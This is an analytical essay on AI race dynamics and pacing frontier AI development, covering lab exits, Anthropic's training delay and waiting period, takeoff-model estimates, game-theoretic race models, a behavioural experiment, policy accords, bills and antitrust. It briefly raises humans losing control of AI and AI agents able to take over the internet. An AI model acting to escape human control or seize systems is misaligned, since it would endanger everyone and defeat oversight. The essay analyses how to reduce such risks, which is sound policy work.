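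Less than two weeks before the Microsoft deal, Inflection released a model that it said came close to GPT-4. Its problem was that it had few paying customers and the next model would have cost much more, not that its model was bad. Adept said it would have had to devote much of its attention to raising money if it had kept training its own models. Jonas Andrulis, who founded the German company Aleph Alpha, concluded that having a European language model was not enough of a business.

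These cases suggest that building frontier models can ruin a start-up as easily as not building them. All four companies stopped because they could not afford to continue or did not expect it to be profitable. None was ruined by holding back, and each found other work, though it became a much less important company than its founders had planned.

Their departure left no visible gap in AI capabilities. In three of the four exits, researchers moved to companies with far more computing power. Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection's chief executive, took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI and later of its effort to train its own large models. David Luan of Adept went to lead a research lab at Amazon. Noam Shazeer, who had left Google because it would not release his chatbot, returned to help lead Gemini. The field lost three independent developers but kept most of their people, who may even have accomplished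 more at the larger companies.

Mistral, a French company, took Aleph Alpha's place as Europe's hope for a frontier lab. Mistral is not at the frontier either; its Large 4 model passed 39 percent of Amazon's private software tasks. Other companies replaced Aleph Alpha as a supplier, but European governments still cannot buy a leading model under European control.

None of the four was leading the field when it left, and a trailing firm can quit without slowing the leaders. These exits are therefore little evidence of what would happen if OpenAI or Anthropic stopped.

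### The companies that came late

Musk's xAI and Meta tried to catch up by spending heavily. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and the following year it set up a 100,000-GPU data center in Memphis in about four months. By mid-2025 it was reportedly spending around $1 billion a month. Its Grok 4 model led several benchmarks that July, so a company with enough money could go from nothing to the frontier in a little over two years. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026, giving it a richer parent to pay for the next models.

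Meta had released strong open-weight models before it fell behind in early 2025. It responded with a new superintelligence lab, multimillion-dollar job offers and a commitment to spend at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028, a figure that also covers domestic business operations and hiring in general (Fortune, 2025). Within a year, Muse Spark had brought Meta roughly level with the leaders. Both latecomers reached the frontier by spending heavily but didn't stay there, and Meta has yet to make Muse profitable.

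DeepSeek and Moonshot, both founded in China in 2023, came late with less money. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments and prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them, so the company's full costs were far higher. Moonshot raised about $1 billion in early 2024, mostly from the Chinese company Alibaba. Both sums are much smaller than the $13.2 billion that Alphabet spent in a single quarter that year.

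Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro now beats the best closed models on some public tests. In results Amazon published, it scores 78 percent on the software benchmark DeepSWE, ahead of Fable 5.2's 75, but only 59 percent on Amazon's private software tasks, where Fable scores 79. Like most earlier open-weight models, it is good but still some way behind the best closed models.

A company that waits can therefore still enter, and more cheaply than the leaders did, because much of what they paid to discover is now public or easy to copy. This weakens Zuckerberg's case for hurrying. His worry about being out of position makes most sense if companies that fall behind can't catch up, and the experience of xAI, Meta and Moonshot suggests that so far they can. That could change if AI speeds up its own development enough for a leader to pull away. A company may also catch up technically without making a profit.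 Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot publishes accounts that would show whether selling cheap access to a nearly leading model is profitable.

### Who is missing from the comparison

These companies are well known partly because they did something notable, so their record is not a fair sample. Other latecomers spent a good deal without matching Moonshot's success. 01.AI, another prominent Chinese start-up, was founded in 2023, and within two years it had stopped training the largest models and begun building products on DeepSeek's. Start-ups that never raised the money to begin are even harder to count. Looking only at DeepSeek and Moonshot makes entering late seem much easier than it is.

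The same problem affects the companies that never built frontier models. Apple is easy to notice because it is enormous, but AI has badly hurt some smaller companies. Chegg, which sold homework help, lost about half its market value in a day in May 2023 after admitting that ChatGPT was hurting its growth. Training a frontier model could not have saved Chegg, which needed a product that students would still pay for once a good chatbot was free. Its losses therefore don't support the commercial argument, which requires examples of companies ruined because they didn't build frontier AI.

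Four years is also a short time to judge by. Apple could still lose customers to a device designed around AI, and the large builders may still earn a good return on data centers that have barely opened. The record therefore does not show which firms will be richest in 2035, though it does rule out the claim that a firm without a frontier model is quickly ruined.

### Whose loss counts

Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic have the most reason to fear ruin, because they have little to sell except access to their models. If either stopped training new models, its customers could switch to a better one within months, and it might end up like Inflection. But these companies chose that business, so their dependence on frontier models explains why they continue and can't have been why they started.

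A company's ruin is also mainly a loss to its owners and employees. In the worked example, the company that prepares too late loses $1 trillion of business, but most of it goes to a rival, and customers still get the product. If the rival gains $900 billion, society loses only $100 billion. The $200 billion spent on chips that nobody needs, however, is a loss to society in full. Hurrying therefore makes sense for society only if the chance of an early breakthrough is above two in three, while the company would hurry at one in six.

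That calculation leaves out any danger from the model, which would make building it even harder to justify, and any benefit from having a more careful company in the lead, which could make it easier. The calculation also becomes less favorable to the company as the replacement claim becomes more plausible, because the more easily a rival could supply an equally good model, the more of what the company loses would go to the rival, and the less it would matter to the public which of them survives.

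## How much would the field slow if one lab held back?

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, while its rivals remained free to continue. He wanted the time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to projects such as alignment.

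Anthropic also adopted a waiting period, as an experiment. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. The aim is to slow the loop by which AI speeds up its own development. Amodei would like the law to require every frontier lab to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, writes that the inadequacy of the 14-day offer leaves him nearly speechless. Amodei compares the delay with the gap between competitors, and so describes how far it would set Anthropic back, while Häggström wants to know how much later dangerous AI will arrive. A lab can lose much of its lead through a delay that hardly changes that date.

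Outsiders also can't be sure that Anthropic would otherwise have started in November. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle if such a public statement were a cover for racing ahead.

### Days for the delay, weeks for the wait

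The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has estimated what both measures would achieve if they are genuine (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). It uses a model of takeoff, the period in which AI does more and more of the research that improves AI. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the group's latest takeoff model to a later milestone, superintelligence.

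| Restraint | Milestone | Delay to the milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI does all AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI does all AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
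| 60- to 90-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Lifland's figures are medians with a wide spread. The figures for the 14-day wait assume that the wait continues throughout takeoff, which Anthropic has not promised.

The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can keep looking for better training methods, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find, which makes up for most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the resulting delay.

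The wait has a larger effect because it recurs with every new model. Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that the critical stretch takes six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days if all research stopped during them. Gould and Bostock arrive at 37 days because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

How far the field falls behind depends on how fast AI is improving. Early in takeoff, a two-week-old model is almost as good as the newest. Later, two weeks make a bigger difference, and the delays add up. Suppose, to simplify, that the pace of research depends only on the models that researchers may use. Then a short wait for new models delays progress by roughly one waiting period each time the pace nearly triples. So a 14-day wait would delay a milestone by two weeks if the pace has nearly tripled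 by then, and by four weeks if it has risen about sevenfold. Gould and Bostock's estimate of 37 days is longer than Lifland's two weeks mostly because it is measured to a later milestone, so the two don't really conflict.

None of these delays is close to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. By contrast, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that a rule limiting capability research to 15 percent of labs' compute from January 2027 would delay the fastest part of takeoff by about a year. A cap slows research immediately, while the benefits of a deployment lag come mostly in the long term, according to *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026).

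All these estimates also depend on uncertain assumptions about takeoff. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapted the AI Futures Project's model and found that changing only how quickly AI gets better at judging which research is valuable moved the white-collar milestone from June 2027 to February 2029. This is a good reason not to treat 37 days as a precise figure, though a 20-month error in the date needn't mean a large error in the delay, because the dates with and without a wait would both move.

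### A small delay without any rivals

The estimates of two or three days are small because Anthropic's own research continues, so a defender of the labs would be wrong to cite them as evidence that somebody else would fill the gap. The same reasoning would lead to much the same numbers if Anthropic were the only AI company in the world.

Rivals could make the effect on the field either smaller or larger. A wait that sets Anthropic back four weeks delays the field by four weeks only if no other lab reaches the same point sooner, and in November OpenAI tied Anthropic's best model in about a week. But OpenAI might feel less pressure to hurry if Anthropic slowed down. Estimating the net effect requires modeling how rivals choose their own speed.

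### What a lab gains from speed

The economist Li Gan models a race among three equal labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers. The race starts with an AI system that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

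In Gan's model, if all three labs spend half their compute on capability research, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, such as humans losing control of AI. Both figures come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Going slower reduces the danger because safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives. In the model, a year of safety research cuts all later danger by almost two thirds.

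Even a large cut in capability research produces only a short delay, though. A lab that halves its capability research, from 50 to 25 percent of its compute, takes 22 months instead of 18. This is partly because quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. Also, compute doubles every six months whatever the lab does, so a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

A lab that finishes a month sooner gains in two ways. It earns its money earlier, which matters because Gan discounts future money at 0.25 percent a month (r). It also becomes more likely to win commercial leadership. This second gain depends on how much leadership is worth, which Gan sets at half of the industry's total value at the end of the race (π = 0.5), and on how much a head start helps. Gan sets the effect of a head start at κ = 0.075, so each month of lead improves a lab's odds against any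 one rival by about 8 percent. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level.

When N labs are tied, the better odds from saving a month raise a lab's expected value by a fraction κ(N−1)π/N. For three labs, that is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 / 3, or 2.5 percent. Adding the discount rate brings the total gain to 2.75 percent a month.

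Against this gain, the lab weighs the danger. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. Gan writes V for the amount by which total danger would fall if every lab took one month longer. (V measures danger by adding up each month's risk, so it is not the same as percentage points off the final probability.) A lab that slows down alone removes only its own part of the danger, V/N. It therefore settles at the speed where V/N equals the gain from a month, r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's condition for a racing lab:

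V = Nr + κ(N−1)π

With Gan's numbers, this is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if a month's delay by everyone would cut the danger by at least that much.

If a common rule binds every lab, they all finish together, so none gains on the others, and a month's delay reduces the danger from all three projects. The condition becomes V = r, or 0.25 percent, which is one thirty-third of the racing lab's figure.

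Suppose that the danger would fall by 2 percent if all three labs waited one more month. Together they would accept the delay, because they would give up only 0.25 percent. A lab that waited alone would achieve only a third of that reduction, about 0.7 percent, and would give up 2.75 percent. Each lab therefore keeps going, although all three would prefer that everyone wait.

Gan chose κ, which sets how much a head start helps, so that the labs in the model would spend 50 percent of their compute on capability research. He did not measure it. The model therefore can't be used to prove that the prize drives real labs, only that something strong must be driving them if they race this fast despite so much danger. If a head start had no effect on the prize, the labs would spend just 0.33 percent, and the risk would fall to 12 percent. If they still competed for the prize but each counted the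 full danger of its own research, they would spend 3.1 percent, with a risk of 33 percent. Competing for the prize and not counting the full danger strengthen each other, so neither alone produces anything like the full race.

### One lab holds back

Gan then fixes one lab's research at a lower level and lets the other two choose their best response.

| Research share of the lab that holds back | Each rival's research share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three do |
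|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In the last row, the lab almost stops its research, cutting its share to 0.06 percent. A common rule designed to maximize the labs' combined value would set this share for every lab, stretching the race from 18 months to 69. When only one lab adopts it, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the modelled risk falls by 18 percentage points, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule.

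Most of that fall comes from the lab that holds back. Each lab contributes a third of the danger in the model, so if the rivals had stayed at 50 percent, removing nearly all of one lab's part would have lowered the risk to about 61 percent. The rivals' slowdown accounts for only the remaining four points of the fall.

The rivals' slowdown also has little effect on timing. Gan's formula for arrival dates implies that a lab spending 35 percent on research finishes after about 20 months. If one lab nearly stops, it therefore delays the field by two months, whereas a common rule at the same level delays it by more than four years. The milder restraint in the middle rows delays the field by less than a month.

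One lab holding back thus reduces the risk noticeably but barely delays the technology. This assumes that each project adds a separate risk. The assumption is reasonable for accidents, since two labs have fewer chances to lose control of a system than three. It fits misuse less well, because a terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one capable model.

The lab that holds back finishes four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from one third to about 1 percent. Even if all three labs promised to go at the slower speed, each would gain by breaking the promise unless something enforced it.

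### When rivals speed up instead

In Gan's model, rivals don't always slow down when one lab drops back. Each rival becomes more likely to win, which gives it reasons both to speed up and to slow down. An extra month's lead now improves its chances more, but it also expects to be worth more, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe.

Which effect is stronger depends on the size of the prize, Π, compared with B, the value that every surviving lab keeps whether or not it wins. For labs that start out level, rivals respond to a small cut by slowing down if

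Π/B > N(N−2)

and by speeding up if Π/B is smaller. With two labs, the right-hand side is zero, so the remaining rival always slows. With three labs, the prize must be worth more than three times what each lab keeps anyway. With four it must be worth more than eight times as much, and with five more than fifteen.

Gan's baseline has three labs and a prize of exactly three times B, so it lies on the boundary, where rivals don't respond to a very small cut by one lab. The rivals in his table slow down only because the cuts there are large. A six-week delay to one training run is much smaller than any of those cuts, so the model gives little reason to expect OpenAI or Google to speed up or slow down in response.

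How rivals would respond is also hard to predict in practice. By the spring of 2026, four American companies had models too close to rank. If Gan's condition applied to them, restraint by one lab would make its rivals speed up unless the prize was worth more than eight times what the losers keep. Nobody knows that ratio, but it is lower if customers switch easily and several companies can prosper, and higher if the first company to automate AI research takes most of the market.

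### If the danger is smaller

A 75 percent chance of catastrophe is far above most estimates. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10 percent. But those estimates cover all possible futures, and the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher. He therefore recalculates with 25 percent, which he calls a cautious lower figure.

The race is then less wasteful from the labs' point of view. A racing lab accepts a month's delay only if it cuts the danger by at least 1.7 percent. That is about seven times the 0.25 percent required under the common rule, instead of 33 times. The common rule lowers the risk from 25 percent to just under 4 percent. By the same reasoning as before, almost stopping one of the three projects would lower the risk to 18 or 19 percent, even if the rivals didn't respond.

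The prize also explains less of the gap between racing and a common rule. Its share depends on whether one removes the prize before or after making each lab count the full danger of its own research. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the gap at the higher level of danger and 44 percent at the lower. Below a risk of about 12 percent, the prize no longer explains why labs race. They would spend more than half their compute on research even without it, because waiting costs money and each lab ignores the danger to the others.

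Gan acknowledges other limits. The labs in his model choose a research share at the start and can't change it, even when a competitor pulls ahead. They earn nothing from customers during the race. They also can't choose to spend more on safety, though Gan tests what happens if every lab has to. Raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent lowers the risk only to 54 percent, because the labs respond by putting all their remaining compute into capability research. The common rule maximizes the labs' value and leaves out everyone else's losses, so a rule that counted the public's losses from a catastrophe would probably be slower still. If the race would take less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ makes labs choose the 50 percent that Gan assumes.

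### What follows for replacement and acceleration

Gan's model supports the replacement claim on timing. If one of three equal labs almost stops, the others reach the same capability about two months later, in line with the short gaps between models in late 2026. But labs usually use the claim to argue that holding back would achieve nothing, and in the model it achieves a good deal. A rival can replace the lab's product, but it was going to run its own project anyway, so holding back still removes the danger that the lab's project would have added.

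The no-acceleration claim is weaker at Gan's baseline. His table implies that a lab that races instead of holding back pushes its rivals from 35 percent to 50 percent and brings their finish forward by two months. With a smaller prize, the lab's presence could slow its rivals instead, so a lab that relies on this defense needs some evidence about the size of the prize.

The model also applies when a new lab joins, as Anthropic did in 2021. In Gan's main version, research's share of compute rises from 11 percent with two labs to 50 percent with three. Much of that increase comes from assuming that the industry's total danger stays fixed, so that each of three labs counts a third of it instead of half. If every new project adds its own danger, the third lab speeds up the other two only modestly, and a fourth or fifth may slow them slightly. In every case Gan calculates, total risk rises with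 the number of labs.

Gan's model leaves out two ways that real labs affect each other. First, its labs learn nothing from one another, except in a separate case where every lab publishes its findings at once. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that if American labs slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. Second, Gan's labs don't need a competitor's success to persuade them or their investors that the race is worth entering, whereas Google needed ChatGPT's success before it released a chatbot. For both reasons, two months is probably too low an estimate of the delay if the lab that holds back is a leader whose rivals depend on its work.

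An estimate of the slowdown could be too high because labs compete for the same scarce chips and researchers. When Inflection and Adept gave up on frontier models, much of their staff went to Microsoft and Amazon. If a lab cuts its research and its competitors hire the people and rent the computers, the field may hardly slow at all. The slowdown therefore depends partly on what the lab does with the resources it frees. Anthropic kept the employees it took off capability work and moved them to safety, so no rival gained them.

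## Could rival labs slow down together?

Rival labs could probably slow down together if each could see what the others were building and all believed that racing endangered their own profits. As of December 2026, they have not done so. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) have all said they want to, but no agreement or law limits how fast any of them may improve its models.

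The no-alternative claim is that a lab has no better option than to keep building. Gan's three labs seem to support this, since all of them would prefer a common rule but race when there isn't one. But those labs can't change speed during the race, and labs that can watch and respond to each other may behave quite differently.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Suppose two labs each choose whether to race or slow down. The table gives one lab's payoff in made-up units, and the other lab faces the same choice.

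| | The rival slows | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You slow | 3 | 0 |
| You race | 4 in a prisoner's dilemma, 2 in an assurance game | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if the rival slows, a lab scores 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If the rival races, it scores 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Each lab therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both score 1 when they could have scored 3 if both had slowed.

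In the assurance game, a lab that races alone scores only 2, so a lab does best by making the same choice as its rival. Grace's game had this form. With these numbers, slowing has the higher expected score when the chance that the rival will slow is above one half.

The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game differ only in what a lab gains by racing alone. That gain is large if a lead brings in many customers, and small if it adds a lot to a danger both labs share. Labs in a prisoner's dilemma need an enforced rule, because each would gain by breaking a promise to slow down, while labs in an assurance game only need good reason to trust each other.

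In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield describe a race to the bottom on safety as a problem in which "each agent believes it is in their interest to defect" (quoted in Felstead, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely, which closely match the table: labs benefit greatly if they all show restraint, a lab that slows down alone loses little, a lab that races alone gains little, a race is bad for everyone, and each lab already expects the others to cooperate.

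An older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, had more pessimistic results. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by skimping on safety. Adding teams can increase the danger, and so can enmity, meaning how much each team would hate to see another win. More surprisingly, the danger also rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that cutting a corner could put it in front. But these teams, like Gan's labs, choose only once and can't change their choice later.

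### Two firms that can watch each other

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-maximizing firms that can change speed at any time, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents things like alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between zero and one that neither firm can change.

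There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk can grow as the firm goes further above. A pause does not remove this risk immediately, because a model that is already too capable stays dangerous until safety catches up.

Fudenberg and Koh model a firm as earning e^(αA − βB) at each moment, where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. The firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β. They assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when both advance equally.

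Suppose, using invented numbers, that α is 50 percent a year, β is 30 percent a year, safety advances at half of full speed, and the risk of disaster is the same at any distance above the threshold. If both firms race, their profits grow by 20 percent a year until a disaster happens. If both stay level with the threshold, their profits grow by 10 percent a year and there is no danger. Racing together adds 10 percentage points of growth, so the firms are better off staying level with the threshold if the risk of disaster is above 10 percent a year.

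The calculation is different for a firm slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. If this firm halves its speed, it loses 25 points of growth, because the rival advances just as fast either way. In return, it avoids the danger until the rival catches up. Slowing down is worthwhile only if the risk is above 25 percent a year.

| Risk of disaster above the threshold | Is racing stable? | Is pacing stable? |
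|---|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Yes | No |
| Between 10% and 25% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 25% | No | Yes |

"Stable" here means neither firm would gain by changing course alone. In general, the lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper one is (1 − g)α. When the risk grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh compare these cutoffs with an "effective hazard", the constant risk that would make a race worth the same to the firms as the growing risk does.

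Pacing can be stable because a firm that breaks away gets no lead. Its rival notices and races too, which leaves the firm worse off than if it had kept pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that if both firms prefer pacing to a mutual race, the threat of racing forever after any breach is enough to keep them pacing.

In the middle band of risk, the firms' situation is like the assurance game. Both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm with a small lead slows until its rival catches up, and then both race. The firm earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start, a small loss but enough that a profit-maximizing firm will still race.

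### What makes pacing easier

Fudenberg and Koh find that greater danger and faster progress on safety both favor pacing. If safety advances at 80 percent of full speed instead of 50, the cutoffs in the example fall from 10 and 25 percent to 4 and 10 percent, because the firms give up less growth by waiting for safety. Patience also favors pacing if the danger grows during a race, because a patient firm gives more weight to the worse risks that come later.

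Fierce competition for customers can also help rival labs slow down together. Suppose β rises from 30 to 45 percent, so that progress mostly takes business from the rival. If both firms race, their profits then rise very little, and the lower cutoff falls from 10 percent to 2.5 percent. The upper cutoff stays at 25 percent, so over a much wider range of risks, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

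Starting late makes pacing harder. If the frontier is already far above the threshold, a pause means a long wait during which the labs give up growth and remain in danger. If the gap is large enough, they prefer to keep racing. Labs that would slow down together today might therefore be unwilling to after another year of racing.

The firms in the model count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to everyone else. Pacing would presumably also be easier if a firm that slowed down could move its staff to safety research, as Anthropic did, and so raise the threshold faster. But the model has only two firms, while real labs must watch several rivals, any of which could start a race.

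### Hidden models

The threat of a matching response deters a breach only if rivals would notice it quickly, and labs often keep new models to themselves for months. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between when a firm develops a capability and when it deploys the result and its rival sees it. During the lag, the firm can race in secret. Once its rival finds out, both race at full speed and the rival can never catch up.

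Pacing still fails if the risk is below the lower cutoff, and it can survive any lag if the risk is at or above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. In the example, if the firms discount future profits by 25 percent a year, the formula allows a lag of about five months when the risk is 11 percent a year, and a little over two years when it is 15 percent. Near the lower cutoff, an ordinary period of pre-release testing, such as the seven months OpenAI spent on GPT-4, could therefore hide enough progress to make pacing collapse.

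Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside each company to report on AI models before release. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reached the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model could not respond to what they learned. Real labs revise their plans often, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer model fits them better, at least while a lab that finds itself behind still has time to catch up.

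### An experiment with a race

Companies may not calculate as well as the firms in a model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race between two players. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

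A player who won or tied could suffer a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of the player's choices that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

The researchers predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people play more safely, and that people who were more willing to gamble in a separate test would play less safely. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent.

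Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people. The clearest was that players responded to their opponents' moves. When a player was level in the race and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by 80 to 90 percent.

Players who had fallen behind also chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of making an unsafe choice by about a quarter. The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one version of the analysis, chance alone would produce a pattern this strong about 5 percent of the time, and in another version 11 percent. The pattern also disappeared among players who had just made an unsafe choice.

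In this experiment, the danger fell only on the player who took the risk, and the players weren't running companies. Still, their habit of responding in kind is what an assurance game rewards, and it makes the opening move important. In a simulation of the same game, the most successful strategy was to copy the opponent after starting unsafe if the maximum risk was 60 percent, or after starting safe if it was 90 percent.

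### What the labs have proposed

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, and the chief scientists of Google DeepMind and Meta AI. The statement says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

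The signatories asked for the means to slow down rather than a slowdown itself. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that the labs may need to coordinate. Such knowledge is important in an assurance game because a lab that would like to slow down may still race if it doubts that its rivals know coordination may be needed.

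Amodei's September essay set out a plan in three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

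Anthropic committed to the first step alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, this step shortens the lag. Without it, the labs would have trouble enforcing the limits in the second step.

Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all responded in agreement on the same day. Altman also promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI. Musk wrote "Dario is right", though Berkowitz points out that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centers. A few days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, 2026), but labs can cooperate on safety in many ways without any of them slowing down.

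### The accord and the bills

On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It does not limit the speed of AI development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei is more positive and writes that the accord recommends steps similar to embedding evaluators. If the companies follow through, they could at least see more of what their rivals are doing.

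Congress could impose the same rule on every lab, which would work even if the labs were in a prisoner's dilemma. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, describes three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026): Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

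The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to a common rule on pace, because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. In September, Amodei worried that AI agents capable of taking over the internet could be only six to twelve months away.

None of the three is law. *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In his November essay, Amodei asked for legislation that would limit how fast AI can improve itself and provide a way to pace the frontier in general. Labs can support or obstruct such legislation.

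### Antitrust law

Without new legislation, labs that agree to slow down risk violating antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Judges weigh the benefits of most agreements against the harm to competition, but they usually condemn agreements to restrict output without considering the benefits. An agreement to delay models could count as restricting output. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed four ways to organize a pause for labs whose models fail a test of dangerous capabilities, and Felstead examines them.

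| How the pause works | Felstead's view of the antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, without any agreement | Low |
| The labs sign a contract to pause | Considerable |
| Each lab promises a shared outside auditor to pause if any lab's model fails | Uncertain, with some chance that a court would weigh the benefits |
| The law requires a pause | None |

Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for agreeing to slow down. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs rely entirely on public statements and press reports, and describe a deal that the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". As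 evidence of intent, they cite Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption.

The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A friendlier administration could promise not to sue, but private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still bring their own cases.

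Lawyers disagree about how much of an obstacle antitrust law is. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors about a harder case: whether a joint slowdown of new capabilities should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

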